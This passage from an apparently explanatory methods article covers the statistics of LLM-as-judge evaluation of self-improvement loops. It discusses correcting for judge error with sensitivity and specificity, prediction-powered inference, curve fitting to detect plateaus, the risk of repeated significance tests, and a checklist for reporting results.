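1 + (m − 1) · r

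*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied this correction to the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Five or six of the nine neighbouring pairs remained unresolved in nearly every resample.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to compare ways of calculating intervals, and warns against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 items.

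### Correcting for the judge's errors

Everything so far measures what the judge prefers. To estimate what readers would prefer, researchers need human verdicts on some of the same pairs, from which they can calculate two rates:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the newer version, among those where readers prefer the newer one.
- **Specificity** is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the older version, among those where readers prefer the older one.

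The judge's win rate for the newer version combines its correct picks with its mistakes:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose readers are evenly split between the newer and older versions in two successive rounds, so neither round brings a gain. In the first, the judge picks the newer version in 90% of the pairs where readers prefer it (a sensitivity of 0.9) and the older version in 80% of the pairs where readers prefer that one (a specificity of 0.8). The newer version therefore wins 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 55%, of comparisons. In the second round, the essays are more polished, and the judge more often misses that the older one was better. Its specificity falls to 0.7 while its sensitivity stays the same, and the observed win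 rate rises to 60%.

Applying the formula with each round's own specificity gives the correct 50% both times. But if the researchers reuse the first round's specificity in the second, they get (0.60 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or 57%, which removes only three of the ten points of error in the observed rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points in the wrong direction, with a 95% interval far from zero. The judge was much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's, so one set of error rates couldn't correct both. Researchers therefore need human verdicts for every round they want to correct.

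The correction also adds uncertainty, because the error rates are estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. The paper tests the method on the Chatbot Arena win rates of six models, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and treating human votes as the truth. The correction removed most of the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, much too wide to detect a three-point margin.

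Suppose the judge in the invented study is right 80% of the time in both directions, and readers compare 400 further pairs from the last round. Combining their votes with the judge's 4,000 verdicts, which give a 51% win rate, produces a corrected rate of 51.7%, with a 90% interval from about 46% to 58%, or plus or minus 5.9 points. The readers' votes alone would give a narrower interval of plus or minus 4.1 points. Lee and colleagues derived a condition which implies that, for win rates near 50%, this correction beats human votes alone only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they checked on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough.

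Prediction-powered inference uses the same data more efficiently. It starts from the readers' votes and adjusts them with the judge's:

corrected rate = readers' rate + λ × (judge's rate on the other pairs − judge's rate on the readers' pairs)

The weight λ is larger when the judge agrees more with the readers. Suppose readers prefer the newer version in 50.5% of their pairs, while the judge prefers it in 52% of those same pairs and 51% of the others. The readers' pairs seem to have favoured the newer version slightly, so with λ at 0.6, the estimate falls by 0.6 times the one-point gap, to 49.9%. If the judge's choices don't help predict the readers', λ approaches zero and the estimate approaches the readers' rate.

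With 400 human verdicts, this method gives a 90% margin of error of about 3.4 points, which is still too wide to establish a plateau within three points. With 2,000 verdicts, the margin falls to 1.6 points, which would be narrow enough if the estimate were near 51%.

Arawjo recommends such a correction whenever researchers run tests on a judge's scores, even if the judge agrees well with people. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, false positives were most common when agreement was "almost perfect". As a rule of thumb, a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use below 0.2. The example judge, which is 80% accurate, has a squared correlation of 0.36.

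### Does the curve have a ceiling?

Researchers may also want to fit a curve to estimate the quality at which a loop will level off. They should fit it to strengths, since win rates bend even when progress is steady. In the invented study, the strengths of versions 0 to 4 are 0, 0.49, 0.73, 0.81 and 0.85. The table compares four curves fitted to the results from 1,000 essays per round. A small p-value means the curve fits badly.

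| Curve | p-value | Win rate against version 0 at the ceiling | Predicted win rate of version 10 against version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Under 0.001 | No ceiling | 78% |
| Exponential approach to a ceiling | 0.9 | 71% | 51% |
| Straight rise, then flat | 0.4 | 67% | 50% |
| Logarithm, 0.60 · ln(1 + t) | 0.13 | No ceiling | 62% |

The straight line is clearly wrong, so returns have diminished. The data are compatible with each of the other three curves, including the logarithm, which never stops rising. Even if the exponential curve is right, its ceiling could be anywhere from a 65% to a 77% win rate against version 0, and version 4 is already at about 70%.

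A fifth round would hardly help distinguish the two curves. The exponential predicts that it would win 50.5% of comparisons and the logarithm predicts 52.7%, a gap of only 1.4 standard errors with 1,000 essays. Running the loop to version 10 and comparing that version directly with version 4 would be much more informative, because the exponential predicts a 51% win rate and the logarithm predicts 62%. About 200 essays would usually be enough to tell these apart.

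More essays in the same four rounds would help less. With 4,000 essays per round and the same win rates, both the logarithm and the break would fit badly. But the exponential curve plus a steady gain of half a percentage point per round would still fit well, and that curve has no ceiling. A short chain can show that gains have shrunk, but any ceiling estimated from it depends mostly on the choice of curve.

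### Looking more than once

The researchers in the example had an unresolved result with 1,000 essays and then collected more, which gave them two chances to declare a plateau by mistake. If they plan to test twice, they can keep the total risk at 5% by allowing 2.5% for each test, which means using a 95% interval instead of a 90% one. With 4,000 essays, the 95% interval runs from 49.5% to 52.5%, so the last round is still level.

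Frequent checks cause many more errors. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. Methods designed for a single check, with a nominal error rate of 5%, wrongly found differences between some of the models in 30% to 51% of runs. A test designed to remain valid at every check made this mistake in 1.6% of runs.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends collecting data until the interval is narrow enough, regardless of where it is centred. For win rates near 50%, the width depends almost entirely on the number of essays, so this rule is nearly the same as fixing the sample size in advance. For example, getting a 90% margin of error of 1.5 points takes about 3,000 essays with one verdict each. The essays must be in random order, or the early ones may not represent the rest.

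Stopping the loop itself at the first non-significant round is worse, because small studies will then tend to report plateaus too early. With 100 essays per round, a round with a true win rate of 55% would fail to reach significance about 83% of the time.

### What to report

Singh, Fiedler and Ayyagari each propose reporting rules for neighbouring problems. Adapted to a self-improvement loop, they come to a short list:

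- the margin, the reason for choosing it, and the comparison that decides the result, all fixed before the main data came in
- the number of essays, chains, judges and verdicts, and how many times the researchers looked at the results
- the win rate for every pair of versions, with ties, and the 90% and 95% intervals
- what the researchers resampled to get those intervals
- one of the four verdicts for each judge separately, as well as for the panel
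- each judge's flip rate, from at least five re-runs of a sample
- sensitivity and specificity for each round, with their intervals and the number of human verdicts behind them
- the results of the control pairs
- every individual verdict, with the texts if possible, so that others can repeat the analysis with a different margin
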